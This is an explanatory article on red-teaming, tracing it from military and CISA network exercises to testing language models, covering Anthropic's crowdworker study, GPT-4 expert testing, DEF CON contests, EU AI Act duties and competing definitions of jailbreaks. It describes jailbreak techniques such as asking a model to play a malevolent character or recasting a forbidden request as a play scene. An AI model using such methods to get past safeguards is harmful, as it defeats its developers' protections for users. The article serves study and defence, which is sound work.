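# Red-team attacks on language models: from cybersecurity exercises to jailbreaking

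## What is a red-team exercise in cybersecurity?

In a red-team exercise, an organisation authorises an attack on its own defences to find weaknesses before a real adversary does. The attackers are called the red team and the defenders the blue team. Armed forces first used the method in war games. Computer security staff then adopted it for networks, and AI developers have since borrowed it to test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

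The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for the federal government, defines a *red team* in its public glossary as a group of people authorised and organised to imitate how a likely adversary would attack an enterprise. NIST describes a *red team exercise* as reflecting "real-world conditions" and providing a comprehensive assessment of how well the organisation can protect itself.

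A red team may do exactly the same things to a network as a criminal gang, but it has authorisation, normally from the owner of the systems. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which runs red teams for other bodies, tests the operators of critical infrastructure such as water systems only when they ask. However, the law lets CISA look for weaknesses in federal civilian agencies' systems with or without their permission, as it notes in its advisory on one of its SILENTSHIELD assessments, carried out in 2023.

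Adversary emulation means copying how a particular kind of attacker works, which is narrower than trying whatever might succeed. The SILENTSHIELD team began by imitating a sophisticated nation-state, working patiently and taking care to blend in with ordinary traffic. After reaching its first objectives, it switched to a wider and often cruder set of tools because it now wanted the defenders to notice.

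The real-world conditions in the definition are hard to arrange. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, has complained that the leaders of military exercises seldom let troops experience realistic effects of a cyberattack because they fear spoiling the rest of the training. It says this creates "a false sense of confidence".

According to NIST, a red team's purpose is to improve the defences by demonstrating what a successful attack would do and what already works for the blue team, so a break-in with no report afterwards would not qualify as a red-team exercise.

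### From war games to computer networks

*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna et al., 2024) dates the practice to the 1960s, when the US military ran Cold War simulations to anticipate Soviet threats. Red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. The RAND Corporation, a think tank, ran some of the early simulations. The idea was already loose enough to cover procurement, and Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, used a red team and a blue team to work out which company should get an aircraft contract.

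Eligible Receiver 97, an exercise the US Department of Defense held without notice from 9 to 13 June 1997, brought red teaming to the attention of people responsible for computer networks. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) reconstructs the exercise from declassified documents. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, supplied the red team, which played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces who wanted to pressure Washington into changing its policies. The first phase targeted civilian infrastructure, notably the power grids and emergency telephone lines of eight cities. The second targeted the military's telephone, fax and computer networks, starting with Pacific Command and moving on to the Pentagon. A third phase, almost unknown until those documents were released, combined the hacking with physical attacks, including the staged hijacking of a ship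 at sea.

Officials were alarmed by how little the attackers needed. According to Security Magazine, the rules limited them to software that anyone could get from the internet. SC Magazine, drawing on a book by the journalist Fred Kaplan, reports that they entered the National Military Command Center on the first day, and that many systems had very simple passwords or required no login. Keith Abernethy, who chose the red team's targets, later recalled that the attackers had the blue team "on the run by the third day" after using about 30% of what they had prepared.

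The exercise also exposed weaknesses unrelated to software. A Marine general who observed it recorded that defenders struggled to tell ordinary crime from a directed attack, so they could not settle whether the police or the military should respond. In December 1998 the Department of Defense set up its first joint command for defending computer networks, a forerunner of today's US Cyber Command. Martelle says the exercise led directly to this command, though a real intrusion a few months after the exercise had exposed the same gap.

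### An engagement from start to finish

Much about Eligible Receiver remains classified, so a more recent case better shows how an engagement runs. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes about three months of red-team work against an unnamed US critical infrastructure organisation that had asked for the test.

An engagement begins with the two sides agreeing on written rules of engagement. These set out the scope (which systems the red team may attack), the systems that are off limits, the permitted methods, whom to call if something goes wrong, and how the team will report. A few of the organisation's staff, whom CISA calls trusted agents, know about the exercise and act as go-betweens. In this case they told the red team which address ranges held the organisation's sensitive business systems, and later named administrators' workstations and the networks containing operational technology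 (the computers that run physical equipment) as priority targets. Rules of engagement also limit the damage. CISA's team used mock data to test whether it could smuggle data out, and its simulated ransomware encrypted nothing.

The agreement is based on a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, and what access and resources they have. CISA's team played an outsider who had public and commercial tools but no prior knowledge of the organisation's technology, and who wanted lasting, unnoticed access to its most sensitive systems. If the threat model had instead described a disgruntled employee, the team would have started inside the building with a working password.

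Reconnaissance comes next and consists mostly of reading. The team researched the organisation's network, security products and staff, and inferred email addresses from the organisation's usual pattern. It then sent 13 employees phishing emails, which are designed to trick the recipient into running a malicious program. One employee replied and ran two malicious files, but neither let the team in because of a technical control the team had not discovered.

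So the team went back to scanning, the search for machines and services that an outsider can reach. Using public search engines such as Shodan and Censys, which index devices exposed to the internet, the team found an old, unpatched service. It also found a web shell on the organisation's web server, a small program that lets a visitor run commands on the machine. The defenders hadn't known it was there, and thought an outside tester had probably left it behind during an earlier programme that invited people to look for flaws. The web shell gave the team its first access, and the team reported it to the trusted agents immediately because a real intruder could have got in the same way.

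Access to one machine is seldom very useful by itself, so intruders look there for passwords and keys that open others. Here the web server's account had more rights than it needed, which gave the team access to a shared file store containing the home directories of hundreds of users. The team took 61 private keys, which are files that can be used instead of passwords to log in to other machines, and a working username and password stored in plain text. Two of the accounts had full control over hundreds of servers. Within a week the team had set up hidden access to four servers, using a different technique on each so that the discovery of one would not reveal the others. About two weeks after first getting in, it took over a domain controller, the machine that controls who can log in to what across a Windows network.

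The team reached only part of its goal. It got into several sensitive business systems and the administrators' workstations, but never found a route to the operational technology network. It opened a monitoring interface for that equipment through an employee's account, but went no further because little time remained.

The blue team had missed its first chance to detect the intrusion, because nobody read the alert that security software raised when it blocked the phishing attempt. The defenders began to hunt for intruders only after CISA sent an official notice about the web shell. They took the website off the public internet but left the server running, and declared an incident a week later. Over several weeks, they cut the red team back to four machines. They also caught it on one important server after noticing that someone was using a key to log in at unusual times. When defenders find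 suspicious activity like this, the trusted agents tell them whether it belongs to the exercise or to a real intruder, a step called deconfliction.

Eventually the red team and the trusted agents agreed that the defenders should stand down and only report what they saw. This was a sensible use of a limited engagement, but it makes the result harder to interpret. CISA's notice had tipped off the blue team, which, after the stand-down, no longer tried to stop the red team. The access the red team gained afterwards is good evidence of weaknesses in the network, but much poorer evidence of whether a real attack would have got that far.

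After the stealthy phase, CISA staged 13 deliberately noisy events to provoke a response. The team failed to send a gigabyte of mock data out of the network in one piece but succeeded with blocks of 100 megabytes. Simulated ransomware appeared on nine users' screens. Two users reported it, and another kept closing the window and went on working. When the team created new accounts with administrator rights, no alert appeared because someone had disabled it. The trusted agents had the alert switched back on, and it appeared when the team repeated the action.

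The report is what makes an exercise worth its cost. CISA's findings covered the technical faults, but the most uncomfortable one was that management had accepted the risk of outdated software on the web server despite the security team's warning. After an outside tester exploited the flaw, the organisation put a protective filter in front of the server but set it only to monitor traffic, not block it. After the report, the organisation is responsible for fixing the problems, sometimes with help. In the SILENTSHIELD assessment, the red team spent three of the eight months working with the defenders, showing them how it had evaded existing alarms and proposing new ones.

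### Similar attacks on two blue teams

In August 2026 CISA published the results of two assessments it had run at the same time with similar methods, one against a government organisation and one against a water utility. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, reports that three employees at the utility clicked a malicious link, and that the defenders quarantined the three workstations after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. At the government organisation, the red team took control of the network and eventually read the security staff's email, where it could see alerts about its own activity arriving and going unanswered.

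According to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026), thousands of false alarms buried the real ones at the government organisation, and its several security centres could not see each other's data. Analysts had little authority to act. They dismissed one genuine alert as a false positive after failing to work out who owned the server.

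The utility's quick response left CISA with nothing further to test, so the trusted agents gave the red team access to an ordinary machine so that it could continue, which security staff call an "assume breach" exercise. The team then found similar faults to those at the other organisation, including passwords in plain text, and gained control of the utility's network too, though the defenders detected it again near the operational technology. Bennet (2026) adds in *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* that each organisation received a detailed findings report.

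A list of flaws would have made the two networks look alike, but the important difference was how people responded when an alarm went off. The comparison is limited because it covers only two cases and the attacks were not identical. At the government organisation, the phishing emails came from an internal address, which makes them easier to trust.

### How a penetration test differs

A penetration test is narrower than a red-team exercise. The testers try to search a named system thoroughly for exploitable flaws, usually with the defenders' knowledge, and list what they find. A red team pursues a goal across the whole organisation, deceiving staff if the rules allow it, and the defenders generally get no warning. The team needs only one route to the goal and may never look at the others, so its report is a poor inventory of flaws.

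The term "blue team" usually means the group that defends a network against the red team over a significant period, while a neutral "white team" helps set the rules and referees the exercise. NIST also uses "blue team" for a group that examines a customer's network and recommends fixes, often before a red team arrives, so that the network is as secure as possible when the attack comes.

The three-month CISA case illustrates why an organisation might pay for both a penetration test and a red-team exercise. A competent penetration test would have found the unpatched service, but the organisation's own security team already knew about it. The red team added evidence of how far an intruder could get from there and how long the defenders would take to react.

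### Reporting and cataloguing flaws

A red team sometimes finds a flaw in a product that thousands of other organisations also use. Announcing the flaw immediately would help attackers exploit it, but keeping it secret would leave other users exposed. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishes it after an agreed delay, commonly 90 days. The agreed date gives the maker time to prepare a fix and a reason to finish it quickly.

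Warning an organisation privately helps only if it acts on the warning. In the SILENTSHIELD case, the team got in through a flaw in an Oracle product and promptly told the trusted agents. A patch for the flaw already existed, but the organisation took more than two weeks to install it. About two weeks after the team got in, working attack code for the flaw appeared in a popular public toolkit, and CISA found that an unknown third party had exploited the flaw.

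That flaw is listed as CVE-2022-21587. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that numbers each specific flaw in a specific product, so that the maker, the customers and the people who write scanning software know they mean the same flaw. A separate list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), sorts flaws into classes. The unpatched service in the three-month case had a flaw of class CWE-611, a well-known type of mistake in handling XML, a common data format. Many unrelated products have had a CVE entry for their own instance of it. A maker can patch a CVE, which closes that hole for every customer who installs the patch, but programmers can only prevent a whole class of flaws by learning to avoid the mistake or building tools that make it harder to make.

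Red teams exploit many weaknesses that neither form of record lists as a product defect with a patch to install. The Hacker News lists an unsafe default setting, passwords in plain text, and cloud access keys that never expired among the main causes of the government organisation's compromise in 2026. These are local choices that each organisation has to find and undo for itself.

### Terms for language models

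Red teams can also target a language model (often just "model"), which is a program trained on text to produce text in reply to a user. The text the user gives it is called a prompt. A company that builds a product on a model can also write a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's text. For example, a travel company might use one to instruct the model to discuss only the company's bookings. The model receives both the system prompt and the user's prompt as text.

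Verma and colleagues divide model training into stages. In pre-training, the model learns the patterns of language from a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it on chosen examples so that it gives relevant answers, and adjust it further using human judgements about which replies are better. Part of this work is safety training, which teaches the model to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon.

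A safeguard is anything that limits what a deployed model outputs, such as safety training. Safeguards outside the model include filters that check the user's input or the model's output, and monitoring that flags suspicious accounts. The provider's usage policy sets out what people may use the model for. Verma and colleagues recommend starting from such policies when deciding what should count as harmful behaviour in a test.

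Most people use the best-known commercial models through a website or a programming interface, while the provider keeps the model on its own computers. But the developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone can download, run and alter them. Users can then leave out the provider's filters and account monitoring, and retrain the model until it stops refusing requests.

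## How did red-teaming come to be applied to language models?

Security researchers called for red teams to attack AI systems several years before most people had used a chatbot. When developers later applied the practice to language models, they still deliberately attacked their own products but changed who did the attacking and what counted as success.

### The 2018 proposal

In February 2017, specialists in AI, cybersecurity, drones and counterterrorism met at a workshop in Oxford to discuss how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), the report based on those discussions, made four main recommendations. One was that AI researchers should borrow good practices from fields with more experience of technology that can be used for good or harm, such as computer security. The report gave the example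 of red teaming, which the workshop's participants considered clearly valuable.

They described the practice much as a security professional would, but they already wanted AI developers to use red teams to discover and fix "safety issues" as well as security vulnerabilities. By AI safety they meant keeping systems from causing unintended harm, which can occur without an attacker. People still disagree about whether one exercise should cover both safety and security.

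Brundage and colleagues thought two areas especially suitable for red-teaming. One was the use of AI in hacking and in defending against it. The other was adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs designed to make a model err, such as a picture altered so that a program misidentifies it. Researchers had written many theoretical papers on such inputs but had only just begun to test real systems methodically. The report left open whether a red team could find most of the serious flaws in an AI system or whether there were too many ways to attack one. It also left open who should run the exercises and how organisations could share what they learned without teaching attackers.

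### Microsoft's early AI red team

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018, before chatbots were common. The team worked on other machine-learning systems, which are programs that learn a task from examples.

Hyrum Anderson, a Microsoft engineer who had co-written the 2018 report, described one exercise by the company's red team at a security conference in early 2021. According to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models*, the target was an internal web portal for requesting computing resources, where a model decided which physical machine would handle each request. The red team began with a valid login, assuming a real attacker could get one by phishing. It found that anyone could read the model's training data, and used the data to build a rough copy. Because it didn't know what monitoring surrounded the real model, it experimented on the copy offline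 to work out which requests would make the system put too much work on one machine. It then logged in through a different account and made those requests, which starved the other programs on the same machine of computing resources.

AVID (2023), a public database of AI flaws, has an entry for what appears to be the same exercise. It lists ordinary intrusion steps, such as finding a valid account and taking data out, mixed with steps aimed at the model. A network red team would have recognised nearly all of this. The attackers worried about detection, and the model was the weak point they used to reach a goal outside it.

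The team also automated some of its work with a tool called Counterfit, which began as a set of scripts for attacking individual models. When Microsoft released the tool to the public, it reported that 25 of the 28 businesses it had asked lacked the right tools for securing their AI systems. However, Microsoft (2024) found that Counterfit did not meet the company's needs for generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images), because "the underlying principles and the threat surface had changed". The company built a new tool, PyRIT, for these systems.

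### Anthropic's crowdworkers

The text a language model produces can itself be harmful. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2018 report, later worked on a large study of this problem at Anthropic, an AI developer. The study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), defined red teaming as probing a language model for harmful outputs, by hand or automatically, and then updating the model to avoid them. This definition keeps the attack and repair of cybersecurity exercises, but there is no network to enter and no blue team trying to detect the attack.

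Other researchers had already paid people to provoke chatbots into offensive replies, and one group had begun using a language model to write the attacks. Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks, far more than the roughly 5,000 conversations in a similar earlier dataset.

The attackers were 324 people in the United States, 307 of whom Anthropic recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Most earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations. Anthropic did not select them for knowledge of security or of any dangerous subject. About 50 of them produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and some were much more effective than others. The main results held when the researchers accounted for both differences.

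Each attacker wrote a short description of their plan and then held an open-ended conversation with an AI assistant, trying to "make the AI behave badly". After every message, the attacker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one. At the end, the attacker rated the attempt from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). The researchers let the attackers judge what counted as "harmful" and did not tell them which model they were talking to.

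Anthropic also used the choices between pairs of replies to train a scoring program, called a preference model, which gave lower scores to more harmful replies. It used these scores to measure the attacks and to build two of the four types of model it compared. Each type came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters.

| Type of model | Safety measure | Attacks | Did larger versions resist better, by the program's scores? |
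|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None; one sample conversation sets the format | 5,152 | No |
| Prompted | 14 sample conversations show helpful, honest and harmless behaviour | 21,957 | No |
| Rejection sampling | The prompted model writes 16 replies and the scoring program picks the two least harmful | 3,981 | No, but resistance was strong at every size |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | Further training teaches the prompted model to write replies that score well | 7,871 | Yes |

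The prompted models received so many attacks because the researchers needed data from the largest one to train the scoring program.

The finding about RLHF attracted attention because it suggested that this kind of safety training would work better as models grew. It deserves some caution because the scores came from the preference model, and Anthropic had trained the RLHF models to earn high scores from it. The attackers' ratings of their own success showed no clear trend with model size for any of the four types. Rejection sampling did well on both measures, although the researchers thought its models tended to stay harmless by being evasive.

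In earlier tests with a fixed list of prompts, prompting models with sample conversations had made them noticeably less toxic. Surprisingly, it made no discernible difference against human attackers. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that a fixed list may be less adversarial than a conversation with someone who is trying to cause trouble. If so, this is a good reason to use human attackers, since a developer who ran only the standard test would have thought the prompting worked.

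Attackers reported success about 35% of the time, but other people often disagreed with them. Three reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations and rated it on the same scale the attackers had used. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.32 across attackers and reviewers, and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. Network red teams rarely have this problem because their success is usually clear, as it was when CISA's team took over the domain controller.

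In the sample of attacks that reviewers sorted by subject, the most common subjects were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and unethical but non-violent behaviour such as lying and cheating. Attacks in the last group succeeded relatively often, perhaps because the harm was subtler. Across the whole dataset, 916 attacks tried to extract personal information, and some of the addresses the models supplied were invented.

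The dataset was large but had obvious gaps. Workers were paid per task, so some kept reusing the same template. Others asked for instructions for making bombs or drugs, and the researchers weren't sure that these workers could tell whether the answers were any good. Nobody asked for malicious software, even though the models had been trained partly on computer code. A few of Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, got harmful replies from the RLHF model by asking it to play a malevolent character, a type of attack missing from the thousands of attempts in the published data.

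Anthropic published the attacks after filtering out possible personal information. It judged that they would help researchers more than someone trying to train a harmful model, but said it had decided largely alone because the field had no shared norms for releasing such findings. Ganguli and colleagues also asked who should do the red-teaming and what counted as a successful attempt, questions that were still open four years after the Oxford report.

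### Experts test GPT-4

Ganguli and colleagues proposed bringing in outside specialists as one way to fill the gaps in expertise. OpenAI had begun recruiting them in August 2022 for GPT-4, which was then unreleased. *What is Red Teaming?* describes how this worked. It is a set of case studies from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic.

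OpenAI chose 41 researchers and professionals to test GPT-4 for their experience in particular areas of risk, in fields including chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, disinformation, law, education and healthcare. They tried early versions of the model and versions with safeguards still under development. OpenAI started from a guess about which areas were most dangerous, adjusted the testing as results came in, and repeated it as it added safeguards. It reduced many of the risks through technical changes and policy enforcement, but some remained, and it did not consider the testing comprehensive. It summarised the results in GPT-4's system card, a public document about the model and its risks.

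Microsoft, which planned to build GPT-4 into its products, ran two exercises of its own. After learning of the model in October 2022, it had more than 20 staff from fields such as law, policy, engineering and security explore the model without any Microsoft safeguards. It also gave a few national security specialists access. Later, more than 50 staff attacked Bing Chat, the first Microsoft product to use the model, in weekly rounds with the safeguards in place. They had a list of risks from the first exercise and found more. Microsoft concluded that it needed to test both the model alone and the finished product, because many risks depend on how a product uses the model.

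In August 2023 Microsoft told security professionals that its red team now looked for harm to people using a product normally, while a traditional red team mostly imitates malicious attackers. The team also had to repeat its attacks. A language model can reply differently to the same prompt, so an attack that fails once may work the next time.

Anthropic's 2023 work on biological weapons was closer to the security tradition in that it started with a threat model. Anthropic and specialists first defined what a malicious person might try to do, what stood in the way and which tasks would show whether a model could help. Biosecurity experts then spent more than 150 hours over six months testing the model. Anthropic taught them to jailbreak it, and they worked through a secure interface without the monitoring used on public products. They found that the model sometimes gave detailed, expert-level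 knowledge, though infrequently in most of the areas they studied. Anthropic still called red-teaming AI systems "more art than science" after this work.

### ChatGPT and the DEF CON contests

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and members of the public soon began sharing jailbreaks, prompts that bypassed its restrictions. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that prompts are an accessible way to explore a model for people who cannot see its inner workings. These users were not a red team in NIST's sense, because nobody had authorised them to imitate an adversary and they had no duty to report what they found. But they made this sort of attack familiar, and within a year the White House was helping to organise a contest in such attacks.

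The contest took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a large annual hacker conference. More than 2,500 attackers took part, according to Stanford HAI's *A Few Useful Lessons about AI Red Teaming* (2023). Their challenges, set on eight language models from various companies, included getting a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem or to reveal a made-up credit card number. They could attack only by writing prompts. CSET thought the contest was a great way to educate the public, but hoped that a future one would also allow other hacking methods.

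The organisers made the 2024 contest more rigorous. CSET (2024) reports that everyone worked on the same model, using software from the UK's AI Safety Institute. Participants now had to provide statistical evidence that their inputs were likely to produce bad outputs, rather than just a single bad reply. They also had to show that the behaviour significantly violated the model card, a document describing how the model and its safeguards should behave. Judges reviewed every report by hand throughout the weekend.

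A security flaw is usually a departure from what a system should do. The model card gave the judges a standard to compare the model with, which Anthropic's crowdworkers had lacked. It could not settle every case, because a card can be vague or leave out a kind of harm. CSET also found that most people it spoke to at the conference now took "AI red-teaming" to mean testing a language model with prompts. Attacks on the software around the model had in effect become a separate subject.

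### Competing definitions

Official definitions are mostly broader than this everyday usage. The Frontier Model Forum defines red teaming as a "structured process for probing AI systems and products" to identify harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI defined it as structured testing that looks for an AI system's weaknesses, often under controlled conditions and with the developers taking part. NIST's 2024 guidance on generative AI described similar exercises and added that they stress-test safeguards. *AI Red Teaming*, by Spring and Bawa, gives CISA's definition as third-party evaluation of the safety and security of AI systems.

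| Definition | What testers look for | What they test | Who tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Harmful capabilities and outputs, threats to infrastructure | The full system, including data and applications | Not specified |
| 2023 executive order | Flaws such as discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse | An AI system | Usually dedicated red teams, often with the developers |
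| NIST (2024) | Adverse behaviour, how it could arise, and weak safeguards | A model or a system | Experts, the public or a mix, often with the developers |
| CISA | Safety and security problems | An AI system, treated as a kind of software | A third party |

The sharpest disagreement is about who does the testing. A literal reading of CISA's definition would exclude Microsoft's exercises on Bing Chat because they were in-house, although Microsoft has had an AI red team since 2018. The Forum presents the same exercises as a model example. OpenAI's 41 experts fall in between, because they were outsiders but OpenAI recruited them and chose their subjects. Outside testers have less reason to go easy on a product, but staff usually know it better and can start earlier.

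All four definitions can include both safety and security, but those terms are imprecise. Spring and Bawa cite NIST's glossary, in which security means resistance to intentional, unauthorised acts meant to harm a system. Safety means that the system does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment. A racist joke written at a user's request doesn't fit either definition well, yet hate speech was among the most common targets in Anthropic's study. CSET also argues that attacking only with prompts favours safety and neglects security problems such as the theft of a model or tampering with its training data.

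The results of red-teaming also depend on whether testers attack the model alone or the whole system. Testing the bare model, as Microsoft did first with GPT-4, shows what it can do before anyone adds filters or product instructions, while testing the finished system shows what a user can get out of it. A developer could truthfully say it had red-teamed a product after doing only one kind of test.

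Spring and Bawa think that AI developers exaggerate how new AI red-teaming is. They would treat it as part of ordinary software testing, which has dealt with both safety and security for more than four decades. Unpredictable behaviour also predates language models. In 1986, software flaws in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths. Those flaws depended on the order in which operations happened, and such errors are often hard to reproduce. This helps correct Microsoft's claim that traditional red-teaming is generally deterministic. But a language model's replies vary by design, while in ordinary software such variation is more often a fault to remove.

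In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed industry exercises and the research literature and found that significant questions remained about what red-teaming means and what role it can play in regulation. CSET had already warned that, without a common definition, a legal requirement to "red-team" would be wide open to interpretation.

### What the law requires

Besides defining red-teaming, the 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their red-team tests to the US government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

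Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required "adversarial testing", though it does not mention red-teaming by name. The text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk" to evaluate them using standardised, state-of-the-art methods. This includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" to identify and reduce systemic risks. Providers must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

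This duty applies only to the most capable models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. A small company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model will therefore normally have no duty under Article 55 to attack it.

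The Act focuses on the model and on broad harms to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Article 55 does not specify whether the testers must come from outside the company, how many attacks they must try or what result is good enough. Until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard, providers can rely on an approved code of practice to show that they comply. Those that follow neither must show the Commission that they have complied by other adequate means.

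The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus, which did not change Article 55. It did reword the provision under which the Commission assesses whether codes of practice cover the duties in that article. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the changes took effect on 27 July and postponed the obligations for "high-risk" AI systems. The delay does not affect adversarial testing, which falls under the separate obligations for models with systemic risk.

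Article 2(8) of the AI Act could matter to red teams because it excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it reaches the market, as quoted in Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026). The law firm's later comparison, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the exemption remains. On its face, a developer that never puts a model on the EU market has no duty to attack it. It is less clear how the exemption applies to tests before a release that does go ahead, because Article 55 also requires providers to assess risks from a model's development. The Commission has published its own interpretation of the rules for general-purpose models, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative one.

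## What counts as a jailbreak?

Before people jailbroke chatbots, they jailbroke phones. iPhone owners, for example, did it to install apps that Apple had not approved. *Self-Deception* (Wang, Xie et al., 2023) describes this older practice as exploiting flaws in a device's design or implementation to get past its developer's restrictions and gain more control over it. *Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu et al., 2024) also traces the word to software security, where a jailbreak gives someone privileges that the manufacturer did not authorise.

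The comparison with phones works fairly well, because in both cases a user gets around the developer's limits and can then do more with the product than the developer wanted. The user need not be malicious. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) note in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* that developers and researchers commonly jailbreak models to explore what they can do. A red team does it with permission.

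A phone jailbreak alters the software on the device, whereas someone who jailbreaks a chatbot usually just types text and leaves the model unchanged. A chatbot's limits are also harder to define. They may come from a usage policy, safety training, a system prompt or a filter, and these don't always agree. Much of the disagreement over the definition of a jailbreak is about which of these limits count.

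### Usage policies and built-in restrictions

Some definitions start from the provider's usage policy. *MASTERKEY* (Deng, Liu, et al., 2023) defines a jailbreak as the process by which an attacker uses prompts to bypass the measures that enforce a chatbot's usage policy, so that the chatbot produces content the policy forbids.

Because the policy is public, a tester can decide in advance which requests count, and someone else can check the decision. However, the same researchers found that policies were an unreliable guide to what chatbots refused. They read the policies of four services (OpenAI's chatbots, Google's Bard, Microsoft's Bing Chat and the Chinese chatbot Ernie) and drew up ten categories of forbidden use. They wrote five questions for each category and asked them without any trick.

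OpenAI's policy restricted political campaigning, but its chatbots answered the test questions about it. In the same test, Bard and Bing Chat did not enforce their rules against misleading content. Ernie refused questions about political campaigning even though the researchers found no rule on the subject in its policy. Only Ernie's policy explicitly banned content harmful to national security and unity, so the same reply could break one service's rules but not another's. Deng and colleagues limited their jailbreak experiments to four categories where all four services had a ban and enforced it: illegal use, harmful or abusive content, violations of rights and privacy, and adult content.

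A usage policy also governs what people do with a model, which may not be clear from the reply alone. For example, Liu and colleagues' test questions for OpenAI's rule on campaigning include one about how best to target young voters, which a campaign manager or a politics student might ask.

The other family of definitions starts from the restrictions on the model. Liu and colleagues define jailbreaking as getting around the limitations and restrictions placed on a model. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, defines it similarly in ATLAS, its catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. In technique AML.T0054, *LLM Jailbreak*, an adversary gets a model to ignore, circumvent or override its safety behaviour or guardrails and produce outputs that it is "intended to withhold". The entry also covers models that can use tools, such as a program that sends email. An attacker may jailbreak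 such a model to make it take actions, which is more like gaining extra privileges on a jailbroken phone than obtaining forbidden text is.

This approach has the advantage of describing an event, in which someone got past a limit on the model. It can also cover limits that appear in no provider's policy, such as a shop's instruction that its chatbot should discuss only furniture. But outsiders can't see what a developer intended the model to withhold, so they have to infer it from refusals, some of which are mistakes.

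The two approaches are similar in experiments. Liu and colleagues defined jailbreaking in terms of restrictions, but took their eight forbidden scenarios from OpenAI's usage policy and checked by hand whether replies fell within them. Yu and colleagues defined it as manipulating prompts with the intent to bypass ethical, legal or other constraints set by the developers. They found no universal standard for harmful output, so they also used OpenAI's policy. Researchers thus tend to choose forbidden requests from a policy, and the model's refusal of a plain request shows that a restriction exists.

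### NIST's definition

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". Its example is getting round a model's refusals to misuse it. In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the system's main user and can only send it queries.

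This definition is also based on restrictions, but it is more specific about the attacker. It excludes anyone who alters the model's parameters or plants instructions in a web page for the model to read. The restrictions can come from a system prompt or from safety training. The taxonomy doesn't list forbidden subjects, because the techniques for getting past restrictions are often the same whatever the attacker wants.

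Because NIST's definition uses the word "intended", a failed attempt still counts as a jailbreak, as it does under Yu and colleagues' definition. In everyday use, "jailbreak" normally means a successful attempt. A company that says its model "resisted 1,000 jailbreaks" is using the word in NIST's sense, since a model can't have resisted an attack that succeeded. "Jailbreak attempts" would be clearer.

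### A formal definition

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, give a mathematical definition. In slightly simplified notation, a jailbreak succeeds if

Judge(M(T(P)), P) = true

The table below explains the symbols, using the example of someone who wants to know how to steal a car.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| M | The model, treated as a function that takes a prompt and returns a reply. It has had safety training | A chatbot |
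| P | A harmful prompt that M would normally refuse | A plain request for instructions for stealing a car |
| T | A transformation that turns one prompt into another | Recasting the request as a scene in a play |
| T(P) | The jailbreak prompt | A request to write the scene |
| M(T(P)) | The model's reply to the jailbreak prompt | The scene |
| Judge | A test that returns true if the reply fulfils the malicious intent of P, and false if it doesn't | Does the scene tell the reader how to steal a car? |

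The judge compares the reply with P, the original request, and never sees the jailbreak prompt, T(P). Xu and colleagues explain that the transformation may change the prompt so much that it no longer shows what the attacker wanted. Suppose the model writes a scene in which two thieves drive away in a stolen car, but doesn't say how they started it. A judge who compared the scene with T(P) might record a success, because the prompt asked for a scene and the model wrote a good one. Comparing the scene with P makes it obvious that the attacker has learned nothing.

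Wang and colleagues give a harmless example of the same gap between wording and intent. They asked ChatGPT for a love poem containing a phrase about stealing a car, and it wrote a romance about two thieves. The reply fulfilled the whole request but would not help anyone steal a car.

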